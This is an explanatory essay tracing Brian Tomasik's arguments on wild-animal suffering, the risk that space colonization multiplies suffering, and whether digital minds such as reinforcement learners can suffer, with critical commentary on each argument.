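Academic philosophers were making related arguments in 2010. Horta defended the view that suffering prevails in nature, and on 19 September the *New York Times* published Jeff McMahan's "The Meat Eaters", which is still on the reading list in the EA Forum's *Wild animal welfare*. McMahan argued that if people could end predation without doing more harm than good, for instance by letting carnivorous species die out, they would have reason to do it. Johannsen (2016) grouped McMahan, Horta and Tomasik as writers who think intervention desirable in principle, provided that people limit their ambitions to reflect how little they know. But McMahan's argument covers fewer animals than Horta's, because a world without predators would still contain tadpoles that starve or die of disease, and perhaps more of them.

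### The problem of sign

All these arguments are about what people should do if they know how to reduce suffering. In an unfinished paper, *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), two friends of Tomasik argued that most of the world's suffering is in the wild and that people have a duty to relieve suffering "absent defeaters", meaning unless some other consideration cancels the duty. Not knowing whether a measure would reduce or increase total suffering is a plausible defeater.

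Even when a measure plainly helps the animals it reaches, it is hard to tell whether its overall effect is good or bad. In a 2018 talk, *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering*, Horta gave the example of rabies vaccination, which has helped some wild animals substantially, although governments designed the programmes to protect people and pets. But animals that do not die of rabies have young, and the population grows until food or something else limits it. The benefit then depends on whether starvation is a better death than rabies. One suggestion in the EA Forum discussion *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* is to target unusually terrible diseases, since whatever replaces them will probably be milder. This is reasonable, but it addresses only the effects on the species that receives the vaccine. The wild-animal advocate Cameron Meyer Shorb describes the effects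 on all the other species as the main difficulty even today.

In January 2013 Tomasik posted in spindoctor's thread about what his views implied for everyday choices. He thought the exercise might get people interested, although none of these choices would be a cost-effective way to help.

| Choice | Tomasik's tentative answer | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waste paper towels in a public restroom? | Yes | Deforestation may be good on balance |
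| Leave lights on in a public building? | No | Global warming would probably increase insect populations |
| Recycle? | Only glass and aluminium matter much | Recycling them saves energy |
| Encourage people to buy organic food? | No | Organic fields have many insects, and organic insecticides may be among the most painful |
| Support animal charities? | Yes | "No explanation needed" |

He described all of these answers except the last as highly uncertain. The first two show why, since clearing forest also warms the planet.

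Suppose someone gives up beef from cattle that graze on cleared rainforest, and this saves one hectare of forest. Suppose also that a hectare of forest contains 100 million insects and a hectare of pasture 60 million. These figures are illustrative but about the right size, because Tomasik's lower estimate of 10^18 insects in the world works out at roughly 70 million per hectare of land. Saving the forest then means 40 million more insects are alive at any time. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sentient and, if sentient, counts for a thousandth of a chicken, together they matter as much as 400 chickens. If their lives are bad on balance, giving up beef may have increased suffering, even though it spared some cattle.

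Clearing the hectare would also have released about 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of about 0.45 degrees of warming per trillion tonnes, that would warm the world by about 0.3 billionths of a degree. The change is tiny, but it affects 10^18 insects. If every degree of warming increased the world's insects by 15 per cent, the carbon from this one hectare would add about 40 million insects elsewhere, as many as the clearing removed. Saving the forest therefore reduces the number of insects if the true figure is above 15 per cent, and increases it if the figure is lower. This threshold would be the same if every insect population were ten times larger, so a better census would not settle the matter. Nobody knows the true percentage, or even whether it is above zero. Anyone who thinks that an average insect's life is good would reach the opposite conclusion in each case.

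Tomasik eventually became more confident about the direct effect of habitat. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) criticised Ng for recommending environmental preservation as an animal-welfare measure, and wrote that people should work out their impact on wild animals before deciding whether to eat more or less meat. In the example, he would be right about the hectare itself if forest holds more insects than pasture and those insects' lives are bad, but the climate effect could still outweigh the direct effect.

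### Applied welfare biology and not spreading nature

In *Ideas for Volunteering to Reduce Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik describes applied welfare biology, his name for the field, as working out which environmental choices by individuals and governments help wild animals, and then encouraging those choices. He warns that the analysis must also consider global stability and what other people value, and notes that many of its conclusions tend to favour habitat loss.

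Tomasik discussed how to respond to wild-animal suffering in "Applied Welfare Biology and Why Wild-Animal Advocates Should Focus on Not Spreading Nature", an essay on Reducing Suffering. Topsoil erosion and the loss of biodiversity might reduce suffering because they leave fewer wild animals, but they also make the world less stable, and Tomasik thought an unstable world was more likely to mishandle powerful technology. Habitat destruction is also unpopular. Climate change might not involve the same trade-off, because if it is bad for wild animals as well as for stability, people have two reasons to oppose it. Tomasik thought it was too early to tell, and that climate change might turn out to be good for wild animals. He also worried that others who took up applied welfare biology would consider only the short-term benefit to animals and do harm by ignoring stability.

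The advice in the title avoids most of these difficulties. Advocates can oppose seeding other planets or simulating ecosystems without destroying any forests. In January 2013 Tomasik told a friend that critics could not object that too little was known to act, because the policy was "Just don't do it!" Another friend had suggested in May 2010 that people might also accept the message more easily. People feel little responsibility for what lions do, but they would be responsible for an ecosystem they made, and the common dislike of playing God would count against making one. Tomasik found the idea interesting but had met someone who accepted that wildlife suffers greatly and still wanted to spread it through the universe, because he valued life more than the absence of suffering.

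People can oppose the spread of nature without making ecological forecasts, but they still have to judge whether wild lives are bad. If the average wild animal has a good life, a planet full of them is better than a bare one, at least for those who count happiness. Tomasik replied to a similar doubt in December 2012 that even if wild lives were good there would be "TONS of room for improvement", so humanity's descendants should spread something happier. His reply works if the alternative to wildlife is something better, but not if it is a bare planet.

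### Do animal-rights groups strengthen support for wilderness?

It was also unclear whether persuasion would help or harm wild animals. In his first reply to spindoctor, Tomasik wrote that promoting vegetarianism was probably good for them, because it weakens prejudice against other species, but that most new vegetarians would also want to keep wilderness pristine. Tomasik (2013) developed this worry in *Does the Animal-Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation?*, first published on 15 December. The version now on Reducing Suffering dates from June 2018 and contains much later material, so the 2013 wording may have been milder.

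In his account, groups that promote vegetarian diets almost always mention the environment, and people who change their diet pick up the arguments for it. Once they care about farm animals, they notice that burning a rainforest kills wild ones, and they conclude that saving the forest is good for animals. They rarely ask how much the animals would have suffered had the forest survived.

Some of these people think animals in the wild are mostly happy. Tomasik worried less about them because he had once believed the same. He worried more about deep ecologists, who value natural processes for their own sake and may oppose even gentle help for animals. Supporters of animal rights can reach the same position for different reasons. The philosopher Tom Regan, who did not think the total amount of suffering was what mattered, wrote that wildlife managers should let animals be, and are "neither the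 accountants nor managers of felicity in nature".

Tomasik's evidence that these attitudes are widespread is a long collection of comments from forums, Facebook and Reddit. It shows that many animal advocates hold them, but people who post angrily about wolves are not a random sample, and the comments cannot show that animal advocacy caused the attitudes. Tomasik acknowledged this, noting that concern for animals and concern for the environment often belong to the same set of liberal values, and that a new activist from another background might not share both. Some of his friends began a survey on the question in 2013 but did not publish it because of problems with the method. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, later tested how people respond to wild-animal questions just after reading vegetarian messages. Tomasik found this useful, but it could not show how years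 in the movement affect someone's views.

*Building support for wild animal suffering*, a later talk on the EA Forum, acknowledges that many farm-animal campaigners resist the subject but describes their movement as well suited to spreading the values that wild animals need. Tomasik noticed that many people who worry about suffering in nature came from the animal movement. He still thought it safer to argue for wild animals explicitly than to promote animal rights in general. He wrote that this uncertainty made him doubt whether most animal charities do good or harm, although in January 2013 supporting them had been the one everyday choice he was sure about. In November 2017 he added that even a movement for wild animals could end up defending their habitats once it became popular.

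People who think nature should be left alone will probably also object to terraforming Mars, so an advocate who follows Tomasik's advice against spreading nature may find allies on this issue among the environmentalists who oppose him over forests. Animal lovers who believe that wild animals are happy might welcome terraforming.

### Was AI any easier to influence?

People could do almost nothing directly for most wild animals in 2010. Pearce was the most optimistic person in the pamphlet thread, and even he thought it would take several decades before anyone could look after the smallest ones, with microscopic robots for those in the sea. This is a strong argument against trying to manage ecosystems for the animals' sake, and the sign problem makes it stronger. It does not count against studying wild animals or persuading people to care about them, which needed no new technology and very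 little money. When another Felicifia member, Hedonic Treader, asked in January 2013 how much a charity for wild animals could usefully spend, Tomasik gave these guesses:

| Staff | Cost per year | Expected return on the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | Highest |
| 4–6 | $125,000 | Still extremely high |
| 50 | $1.5 million | High |
| 500 | $15 million | Modest, but competitive with Vegan Outreach, a charity that hands out vegetarian leaflets |

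He had no data behind these figures, but they show he thought a shortage of people, not of useful things to do, was holding the cause back.

Peter Hurford, who ran the forum, doubted that outreach would work as well as it did for vegetarianism unless new supporters had something to do. Giving up meat is a change of habit that strengthens a person's belief. Tomasik answered that most people who support gay marriage or civil rights have no personal action to take either, but that their attitudes still changed the culture. However, those movements had laws to repeal and people who could demand change for themselves, while wild animals cannot speak up and no law would obviously have helped them in 2013.

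In the summer of 2014 Hedonic Treader raised a different objection, arguing that changing minds is hard and that research to make helping animals cheap would achieve more, just as better contraceptives reduce births more than lectures on chastity do. Tomasik thought advocacy was a better use of resources because a movement can correct its course when circumstances change, while the distant effects of research are unpredictable. He added that governments fund large research projects anyway, and that advocates can persuade them to do so. Hedonic Treader rightly warned him against wishful thinking about changing minds in the long term.

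The argument that wild-animal work is intractable would favour AI only if AI were easier to influence, and in late 2012 Tomasik thought the opposite. He sent friends an imaginary dialogue between two parts of his brain. One part says that future computers might contain far more suffering than nature does. The other objects that the long-term future is so uncertain that "we would barely know" whether an action made it better or worse. The first replies that even a one-in-a-billion advantage is worth having when the stakes are large enough. With this reply, Tomasik relies on the size of the stakes and concedes the point about tractability. The same reasoning would justify almost any work with a slightly better than even chance of improving the far future, including outreach about wild animals.

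When he compared the two causes that December, he favored wild animals for the next few years. The subject was concrete, supporters already existed, and an organization was taking shape after about three years of preparation. (Animal Ethics, which Horta co-founded, appeared online in April 2014.) Work on artificial minds would have to start from nothing, and he thought that judging its quality might require a deep knowledge of neuroscience. He also thought that people who cared about insects would more readily care about a strange computer program that suffers, and that a larger base of supporters would help both causes.

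One consideration favoured working on AI. If a single AI came to control the future, its values might last, whereas the attitudes that a leaflet changes may not outlive the reader. Tomasik wrote that influencing the AI's values would then matter most, and he suggested reaching out to young people in mathematics and science. But nobody knew who would build such a system, and it might be a government or an army. He therefore thought that spreading concern widely still made sense, with some extra effort on people likely to be involved in building it.

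In December 2012 he planned to work on wild animals for a few more years and then consider moving on, whether or not the movement had taken off. He asked Hedonic Treader in earnest about starting an organization for artificial minds together, and guessed he would be ready in five to seven years. The Foundational Research Institute began work in 2013.

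## Whether space colonization would multiply suffering, 2011–2013

Bostrom's case for preventing extinction assumes that it would be good for humanity's descendants to fill the galaxies. Space colonization, the spread of Earth-originating life or machines to other planets and stars, could relieve suffering elsewhere, or it could add far more than Earth has ever contained. If it adds more than it relieves, people who work to prevent extinction may be increasing suffering without meaning to.

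By April 2011, members of the Felicifia forum were arguing about whether space colonization would multiply suffering. Hedonic Treader (2011), in *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, cited an estimate that colonization could add 10^41 years of life, and asked whether that life would be free from suffering or would include 10^30 to 10^40 torture victims. Ryan Carey, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, was unsure whether people are happy on balance, but expected them to become more ethical. Another member, DanielLC, thought that people would not build a society that made them unhappy if they could avoid it, and would not waste the universe's limited energy on wild animals.

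Tomasik chose to "punt", supporting neither survival nor extinction. He gave money to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, which both campaign for farm animals, in the hope that any descendants humanity had would want less suffering. He pointed out that if only Earth mattered, human survival could well be good, because people destroy habitat and might one day use up all of nature for its resources. The case against survival therefore depended on what people would do beyond Earth. That July, Ruairi (2011) asked in *feasability of the abolition of wild animal suffering?* whether anyone could redesign ecosystems. Tomasik replied by repeating his 2009 argument that stopping the spread of wildlife might matter more, and added sentient simulations to the dangers.

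### Rob Wiblin's question

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Tomasik in 2012, had earlier asked him for examples of futures with a great deal of suffering. Tomasik (2011) answered with a list of scenarios in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. His draft of 13 December 2011 describes three in a few sentences each: the spread of wild animals, sentient simulations and suffering subroutines. He made major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and the current text dates from July 2019. By March 2013 he had added unforeseen discoveries, an overall probability and most of his replies to the possible benefits of colonization. A forum draft from that month lacks the alien-colonizer calculation and the argument about how long terraforming takes, so he probably added both in October 2013 or later.

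Tomasik doubted that human values would guide colonization at all. Bostrom had described a future in which agents that devote no resources to fun, leisure or relationships outcompete those that do. He suggested that only a singleton, a single agent or government with control over everyone else, could prevent this. Tomasik added that the singleton might be an AI with pointless goals, or might lose its original values as it modified itself. He also doubted that there is a moral truth for a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover and act on, as some people hoped, and observed that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

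Competition might do less damage than he feared, because a humane civilization could expand at nearly full speed and decide afterwards how to use what it had gained. But his argument does not depend on people losing control, since most of the essay assumes they keep it and increase suffering anyway.

### Rescuing animals or spreading them

The most appealing benefit proposed for colonization was Pearce's "cosmic rescue missions", probes that would relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. On his website, HedWeb, Pearce concedes that this sounds like science fiction. He reckons that covering one galaxy of 400 billion stars would take millions or perhaps tens of millions of years, and would need more political cohesion than any present society could organise. He was still presenting the idea at a London conference in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (Pearce, 2025).

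Tomasik called rescuing animals on other planets "a nice idea" but thought colonists were more likely to spread animals than to rescue them. Nobody has found life on other planets, and most of any life there is probably bacteria or plants, whereas Earth's animals are known to suffer. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not spend the energy on a rescue unless they also wanted to mine the planet. There may also be many more planets that could support life than already have it, and small capsules of living material are easier to send than machines that can find animals and help them.

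Some people want to spread life. Tomasik's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014) discusses the ethics of Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it lasts, measured in kilogram-years. Mautner also says that quality of life matters and that people may wish to favour conscious life. In 1973 Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed that aliens might have seeded Earth with microbes. They calculated that a rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach any part of the galaxy within 100 million years. They warned against infecting other planets before knowing whether life already exists there, but seemed to favour seeding them if humanity was alone in the galaxy.

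A capsule of microbes contains no suffering. On Earth, microbes took some three billion years to give rise to animals, and on most planets this might never happen. The harm from panspermia is therefore much less certain than the harm from stocking a terraformed Mars with insects and fish. Philosophers have since taken up the problem, and a peer-reviewed 2022 article, *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, pays special attention to the case in which sentient animals evolve. In a book on future technology, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also discussed the danger of taking wildlife into space. Häggström (2016), in *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute*, wrote that he neither endorsed nor rejected Tomasik's view.

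### Simulations and subroutines

A civilization with computers built around stars might simulate animals for science or entertainment. Tomasik thought researchers might run evolution repeatedly to learn what kinds of aliens are likely to exist, and that most of the simulated animals would die soon after birth, as most animals do in nature. People might also want virtual wilderness for its beauty. In a conflict, an AI might simulate vast numbers of possible battles before fighting one, much as game-playing programs search through possible moves, but in enough detail that the simulated fighters have experiences.

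Colonization could reduce this kind of suffering if aliens were already running such simulations and humans persuaded them to be kinder. In April 2011 Tomasik had suggested that people could offer resources they could easily produce in exchange for fewer suffering computations. Hedonic Treader thought this speculative, because civilizations so far apart in space and time would rarely be at similar enough stages of technology to trade. Tomasik had a more serious objection, which was that humans tend to simulate things like themselves and the animals they know, so their simulations are more likely to be sentient than those of a random alien species. An expedition to reform alien simulators might therefore end up running worse simulations of its own.

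A suffering subroutine is a component of a larger computer system that might itself suffer while doing useful work. Tomasik credited the example to Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future. The candidates were reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. If some of them resembled the processes behind pain in animals, and an advanced AI needed them in huge numbers, Tomasik wrote that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". He again saw a possible benefit in humans persuading aliens to design their systems more humanely, but considered this speculative too. In the following years he wrote at greater length about what would make a program able to suffer.

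Even if programs can suffer, suffering may not make them work better. In Hedonic Treader's thread, Jesper Östman argued that dedicated workaholics produce more than miserable forced labourers, so a competitive economy of digital workers should select for minds that like their work. Hedonic Treader cited Pearce's view that degrees of pleasure could do everything pain does. A strong desire to breathe, for instance, might replace the fear of suffocating. If he is right, efficient machines need not suffer. Östman's main worry was that crude training by reward and punishment might work best for demanding tasks. Tomasik agreed and added the similar case of a program that creates many minds, tests them against obstacles and keeps only the few that do well. Natural selection treats tadpoles the same way, and the program would recreate the problem of surplus offspring in a computer.

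### Unforeseen discoveries

Tomasik thought that a discovery nobody has foreseen, perhaps in physics or neuroscience, might well have the largest effect on future suffering. Such a discovery could reduce suffering, but he expected that most could also increase it. A technology that lets people reduce the number of minds would usually let them increase it too, and people who value life and happiness would push for more minds.

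He allowed for exceptions. If people learned that some routine physical processes involve suffering, they might redesign those processes without giving up much else they value, and few would object. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in large parts of the physical universe. In that case, perhaps only a technologically advanced civilization could reduce it.

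Tomasik argued that an AI that seized control of the Earth would not necessarily end suffering. The standard example, a paperclip maximizer, would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. It would destroy any wild animals in its path and might have no reason to create more. But Tomasik thought an AI able to take over the Earth would be more complex than this. It would need scientists, engineers and robots, some of which might be sentient, and it might experiment on animals or simulate them. He expected some such systems to cause much more suffering than a humane AI would and others to cause less.

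### From animals to machines

Terraforming was the most concrete way for people to spread wild animals, but it would take at least thousands of years by the estimates Tomasik cited. He expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Machines do not need air or soil, so a civilization run by them would have little practical reason to terraform. People could launch panspermia capsules much sooner than they could terraform a planet. Even so, Tomasik thought a civilization advanced enough to spread biological material would probably also send self-replicating spacecraft, which would soon outnumber any living things it sent.

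The energy comparison matters more because it holds even if people do spread animals. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and plants and algae store less than a thousandth of that, so life on Earth runs on about one part in three trillion. A civilization that captured one per cent of the Sun's output for its computers would have about 30 billion times as much energy as all life on Earth. In about twelve days it would use as much energy as life on Earth will use in the next billion years, roughly how long members of the forum expected that life to last.

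Hedonic Treader and Tomasik had both reached a rough version of this by February 2012. In a thread started by Ruairi (2012), *should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?*, Hedonic Treader wrote that rescuing other planets would prevent much less suffering than a space-colonizing civilization would create if it "retained any suffering in its process". Tomasik had been about to say the same. In the essay, Tomasik goes further. Even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and humanity were determined to help them all, he expects that colonization would increase suffering unless the computations that replaced the animals contained extremely little of it.

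On the figures above, "exceedingly little" means that a unit of energy would have to produce less than one 30-billionth as much suffering in the computers as in nature. This looks almost impossible if the computers contain anything like animals, but easy if they feel nothing or if they run Pearce's redesigned minds and those minds feel only degrees of pleasure. The energy argument therefore shows where most of the suffering would be if colonization goes badly, but not how likely that is. DanielLC had drawn an optimistic conclusion from the same fact, reasoning that people would not spend energy on animals when they had better uses for it.

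In Tomasik's 2009 essay, the future victims had been mainly wild animals. Now they were mostly computations, although many might still be simulated animals. Tomasik imagined virtual insects caught in spiders' webs in the background of a living room, and game monsters with minds as complex as those of real animals.

### What the 70 per cent refers to

Tomasik guessed that if humans or their successors colonize space, there is about a 70 per cent chance that this will cause more suffering than it prevents. He introduced the figure with the words "If I had to make an estimate now". In March 2013 he gave about 70 per cent in one forum post and about 75 per cent in another a few days later.

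The estimate counts suffering only. People who think happiness can compensate for suffering could accept it, or a much higher figure, and still favour colonizing space. Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, once gave a 99 per cent probability that colonization would increase suffering and a 1 per cent probability that it would produce more suffering than happiness, though he later withdrew both figures. Tomasik has since said he would put the probability that suffering exceeds happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, slightly below 50 per cent.

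In Ruairi's 2012 thread Tomasik had made a separate set of guesses about that balance, assuming that humans survive and become post-human.

| Outcome | Tomasik's guess |
|---|---|
| Vastly more happiness than suffering | 17% |
| Some more happiness | 5% |
| About the same of each | 25% |
| Some more suffering | 40% |
| Vastly more suffering than happiness | 13% |

Suffering outweighs happiness in 53 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in only 22 per cent. But the extreme outcomes matter most, and a vast surplus of happiness is more likely than a vast surplus of suffering. If a vast surplus is more than about nine times as large as a modest one, these numbers imply that someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should expect a good future, while someone who considers a surplus of suffering twice as bad as an equal surplus of happiness is good should expect a bad one. Tomasik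 leaned towards negative utilitarianism, so he could reasonably doubt that human survival was good, even though the same figures would encourage Carey.

He also guessed the probabilities of particular events, calling them "very intuitive, unmeditated numbers". He put the chance that humans survive and develop artificial general intelligence at 30 per cent. If they do, he gave 15 per cent to terraforming, 12 per cent to panspermia, 20 per cent to massive numbers of sentient simulations and 0.001 per cent to universes made in a laboratory. He had listed the creation of new universes as one of the three dangers in his 2009 essay.

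The 70 per cent is also only a probability that colonization is bad, and does not measure how bad it would be. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the expected result is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If the good outcomes are two and a third times as large, for example because people rescue a great many alien minds, the expected result is zero. Tomasik had reasons to think rescue on that scale unlikely, but this cannot be inferred from the percentage alone.

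In *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013), Tomasik also makes an argument that depends less on probabilities. He compares colonization to the city in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, where everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in misery in a dark room. He argues that people who would reject the city should also reject colonization, which carries a risk of suffering that nobody can remove and would probably contain much more misery relative to happiness than the city does. One difference is that the child's suffering is certain, while the suffering in space is a risk. Tomasik replies that the citizens do not want the child to suffer either. But having a child also carries a risk of terrible suffering that parents cannot remove, and most people do not think this makes having children wrong. Only someone who gives suffering a very strong priority is likely to accept his conclusion.

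He recalls that when he read the story in 2006, he thought objecting to the city meant ignoring how much joy it contained. In 2013 he came to believe that happiness has no value in itself, though by 2022 he again gave it a little value. The December 2011 essay came before the 2013 change, so his concern about colonization did not depend on it.

### If aliens would colonize instead

In 2012 Carey suggested that humanity's expansion might be good only if humans were more altruistic than the aliens who would otherwise occupy this part of the universe. Tomasik later put numbers on the comparison. If colonization by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering and colonization guided by human values causes half a unit, the expected value is −0.5 if humans colonize and −P if they stay at home, where P is the probability that aliens will then come. Colonizing is therefore better if P is greater than 0.5.

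This assumes that human values stay in control. Tomasik supposed instead a probability Q of 0.5 that a rogue AI or ruthless competitors would take over and cause as much suffering as the aliens would. Colonizing then has an expected value of (−1 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.5), or −0.75, so it is better than staying at home only if P is above 0.75.

The threshold rises with the chance of losing control.

| Probability that human values lose control (Q) | Expected value of colonizing | Aliens must be at least this likely to come |
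|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 75% |
| 0.8 | −0.9 | 90% |

Tomasik thought 0.5 was plausibly too low for Q, given how often dominant powers on Earth have fallen. He also doubted that anyone could be more than 75 per cent confident that aliens would come. Nobody has seen any sign of them in a galaxy billions of years old, which may mean that spacefaring civilizations are extremely rare, though he mentioned an argument that they are quite probable.

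The calculation above treats alien colonization as equally bad whether or not the aliens keep control of it. Tomasik then supposed that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI, and varied how much suffering the AI causes. If the rogue AI causes none, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it causes ten times as much suffering as ordinary alien colonization, the threshold is about 95 per cent, because most of the expected harm then comes from rogue AI and human kindness makes little difference.

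The figure of half a unit for human values matters as much as any of these, and nobody has evidence for it. Tomasik chose it because humans are, he argued, much more empathetic than the average animal, perhaps because they care for their young and trade with one another, and because people naturally agree more with their own society's morals than with those of strangers. He noted that any technological species might have needed some of the same traits. People's agreement with their own morals also does not show that their society causes less suffering. He also thought human-designed minds might be more likely to have experiences that people would recognise as suffering. If so, human colonization could be as bad as alien colonization or worse, and it would not be justified however likely aliens were.

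The numbers in this comparison are assumptions for illustration. Tomasik named the comparison as a main reason he was unsure whether colonization would be good or bad. He added that if humans and aliens make similar decisions, humans choosing to stay home might make it slightly more likely that aliens do too, but he considered this point weak.

### Survive now, decide later

Some people argue that because nobody knows whether colonization would be good, humanity should survive and find out. People could stop if they later realise that spreading is bad, or go ahead if they realise it is good and perhaps reduce suffering in ways nobody has yet imagined. Extinction would remove this choice, so survival has "option value".

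LadyMorgana, a forum member from Britain, had worked through a version of this in Ruairi's 2011 thread. She began by thinking it would be good if the world ended, then reconsidered because no one could reverse that decision. But she became suspicious of this argument because it seemed to justify waiting even for someone who was 99 per cent sure that the world contained a million times more suffering than happiness. She compared it to God offering a man two days in heaven for each day he first spends in hell, a good bargain that keeps him in hell forever if he accepts it every day.

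Tomasik objected that the option is valuable only if future people would use it well. He thought that if they discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most of them would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

The value of survival depends heavily on whether future people would colonize space only when doing so would be good. Suppose, as before, that colonization has a 70 per cent chance of being bad and a 30 per cent chance of being equally good, and that extinction counts as zero. If future people colonize regardless, survival is worth −0.4. If they colonize only when it would be good, survival is worth +0.3. For survival to be worth more than zero, they must refrain in more than four-sevenths of the cases in which colonization would be bad.

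Better knowledge might not be enough to achieve that. A classical utilitarian would welcome many futures that Tomasik considers bad, because they contain a great deal of happiness along with more suffering. Classical utilitarians who knew all the facts would therefore go ahead. This makes the option-value argument much stronger for someone who expects future people to share their values than for someone with a minority view.

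Tomasik thought that waiting and learning might plausibly benefit the world enough for those who gain to compensate those who lose, perhaps through concessions to people who want to reduce suffering. He also valued moral reflection, since his own views might be wrong, and thought a thoughtful and tolerant civilization might come to take extreme suffering more seriously. But he feared that whoever was best at exerting power would control the future.

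He did not conclude that people should try to stop colonization, because he thought someone would probably go ahead anyway and he preferred compromise with its supporters to fighting them. He advised working to make a spacefaring future more humane if it happens. Stafforini questioned this advice in Ruairi's 2012 thread. He argued that extinction risks are mostly concentrated in the next few centuries or millennia, while future minds may live over billions of years, so preventing extinction should be easier than improving those minds' lives to a comparable degree.

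Tomasik admitted that Stafforini had a good case. But he did not know whether reducing the risk of extinction was good, and he was unwilling to increase it, so changing society's values was to some extent his only option. He hoped that if people came to object to creating wild animals and suffering subroutines, those attitudes would last. They could last indefinitely if the Singularity Institute, which worked on the safety of advanced AI, learned how to make an AI preserve its goals. He thought the institute was unlikely to succeed.

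## Digital minds as a larger population than wild animals, 2012–2014

Suffering subroutines matter only if computer programs can suffer, which most people find harder to believe than that beetles can. Tomasik took the idea seriously partly because he already worried about the suffering of animals such as beetles. In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, he wrote that he had considered the moral standing of powerless processes inside a future civilization's computers only because he already cared about animals.

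### From insects to programs

Tomasik had argued for insects by multiplying the small chance that they feel by their enormous population. The same reasoning applies to anything numerous enough. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons. If that is enough for the fly to matter morally, a program that does part of what those neurons do might matter too, and people could run any number of copies.

This step also requires that feeling depend on what a brain does, not on its material or layout. Tomasik's example was birds, which lack the mammalian neocortex but have another structure that does comparable work. Insects are a closer match for software. Tomasik's *Machine Sentience and Robot Rights* (2017) described Huerta and Nowotny's model of the insect brain. A moth or bee may visit about 100 flowers in a day and learn which colours, textures and smells indicate nectar. The modelled network could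 also do a standard machine-learning task. Tomasik saw no fundamental difference between the bee and a program that learns which moves in an Atari game lead to reward, though he granted that the bee can do much more.

In 2009, Carl Shulman introduced Tomasik to the idea that the parts of a larger program might matter morally. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011, partly because it alliterated with "sentient simulations". Shulman preferred "sentient subroutines", since some subroutines might be happy.

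### Alice's questions

Tomasik defended the idea in December 2013 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines*, whose current text dates from April 2017. In the dialogue, a sceptic called Alice asks a character called Brian why the parts of an AI should be anything but dumb components, since they all serve one goal and have no need to compete as animals do. Brian answers that sentience evolved on Earth, possibly more than once, which suggests that it is useful. He adds that the processes in a human brain may also compete.

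He relies mainly on global-workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness. According to the theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming sensations at the same time and form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition broadcasts its message to the rest of the brain, which uses it to update memories and choose actions. In this theory, the broadcast is the conscious experience. In LIDA, a computer model of the theory, the cycle repeats about ten times a second.

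Brian points out that many other systems also broadcast information to many receivers. Reporters compete to get their stories on the news, which reaches viewers one item at a time and changes what they remember and do. A stock exchange sends each new price to many trading programs, which record it and adjust. He expects a future AI to contain similar arrangements. It might set several teams of programs to work on string theory and give more computing power to those with better results. The teams might work for degrees of pleasure, as Pearce hoped, or for temporary relief from constant discomfort. If both designs worked about equally well, humane people could make a real difference by choosing the one that uses pleasure.

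These analogies show that broadcasting is common, but a reader who is sure that a stock exchange feels nothing could conclude that broadcasting is not what makes a brain conscious. A footnote to the dialogue cites a summary of a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers. According to the summary, even if conscious information in the brain is always in a global workspace, it is a big leap to conclude that every system with a workspace is conscious. Stan Franklin, who helped run the LIDA project, thought an earlier version of his system was "functionally conscious" but not "phenomenally conscious", meaning that it did what consciousness does without feeling anything. Tomasik thinks this distinction is confused. When Alice asks whether news reports really are conscious, Brian says he does not know.

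Alice's hardest question is how to count systems nested inside one another. A company contains divisions, the divisions contain workers, and each worker's brain contains competing coalitions. If all of them are slightly conscious, it is unclear whether the smallest should dominate the total. Brian leaves this question to "our more intelligent descendants".

The claim that digital minds will outnumber animals requires a way to identify individual minds. A later Reducing Suffering essay, *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 20 programs, one after another, write different data to the same part of a disk. If each "wants" its own data to stay there, 19 have failed, but if each merely wants some data to be there, all 20 have succeeded. Nothing about the disk determines which description is right.

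### Programs that learn from reward

In 2014 Tomasik turned to present-day reinforcement learners, arguing in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that they have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance".

A reinforcement learner is always in some state, such as a position in a maze. It chooses an action, moves to another state and may receive a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and later rewards usually count for slightly less. The programmer defines success, and the program works out how to achieve it.

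In one common method, temporal-difference learning, the program keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect from each state. After each step it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program just received, V(s) is its estimate for the state it left, V(s′) is its estimate for the state it reached, and γ is a discount for later rewards, such as 0.99. Suppose the program's estimate is 5 for its present square and 6 for the next, and it moves without receiving a reward. The error is 0 + 5.94 − 5, or 0.94. The move turned out better than predicted, so the program raises its estimate for the first square and becomes more likely to repeat the move. Once its predictions are accurate, the error falls to zero.

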